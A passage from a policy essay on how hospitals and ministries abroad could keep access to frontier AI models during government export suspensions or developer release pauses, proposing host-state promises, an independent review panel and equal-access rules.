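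The closest thing to a stockpile is an open-weight model running on the ministry's own chips. The 35 H100 processors needed just to hold Kimi K3 in memory would cost about $1.1 million at 2025 prices, before electricity, networking and staff. The ministry could use them for routine work in normal times, which would test whether the fallback works, and switch urgent work to them during an interruption. They would serve far fewer users than a commercial data centre.

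### Notice and a host-state promise

Three months' notice would give a hospital time to test another model. A government that believes an attacker is already using a flaw won't accept such a delay for everyone, but it might for institutions it has already checked. If the June order had exempted hospitals and ministries on a verified register, Anthropic could have kept serving them. The government did much the same for American organisations two weeks later.

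According to RUSI, Microsoft has promised European customers that it would challenge in court any government order to suspend their service. The promise is useful, but it binds only Microsoft, and customers may have no service while the case continues.

The most direct remedy is a promise by the producing country. It could have these terms:

1. The host state licenses exports to listed institutions in advance, including access to future models.
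2. It can suspend a model only for a specific security reason, which it explains in confidence to an independent panel.
3. The suspension ends after 14 days unless the panel agrees to extend it.
4. Members keep the previous model in the meantime.
5. The host state doesn't use priority orders to take members' reserved capacity.

Under the third term, foreign institutions would have regained access on 26 June 2026, the day the government let American organisations have Mythos 5 again.

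Governments have made narrower promises of this kind. In June 2022, WTO members agreed not to restrict exports of food that the World Food Programme buys for humanitarian use. But they kept the right to take measures for their own food security, and they may use that right when the programme most needs the promise. The EU's exemption for COVAX shows that a government can protect an international buyer even during a shortage, but the EU granted the exemption voluntarily and could have ended it.

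The US government would probably insist on deciding for itself what threatens its security, and no panel could force it to restore a model. The promise would still attach more serious consequences to an interruption, because the government would have to give a reason, members could suspend their own obligations in return, and the developer's deposit would pay for a substitute.

### When the developer decides not to release

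A host state can promise not to block deliveries, but it can't deliver a model the developer withholds. Developers have withheld models since at least 2019, when OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages because it feared people would use the technology for disinformation. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved, and had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks.

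An access clause that forced Anthropic to release a model it considered unsafe would penalise it for being cautious. A better rule would give members the same access as similar customers in the developer's home country. If an American hospital can use a model, a listed hospital in Kenya should be able to use it under the same safeguards. The arrangement of 26 June would break this rule, because the government approved only American organisations. Anthropic's November pause would comply if it applied to customers everywhere.

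The rule would not stop a developer from using an unreleased model itself. Anthropic planned to wait only 14 days before using each new frontier model in its own research on AI capabilities, so even a pause that treated all customers equally could leave them further behind Anthropic.
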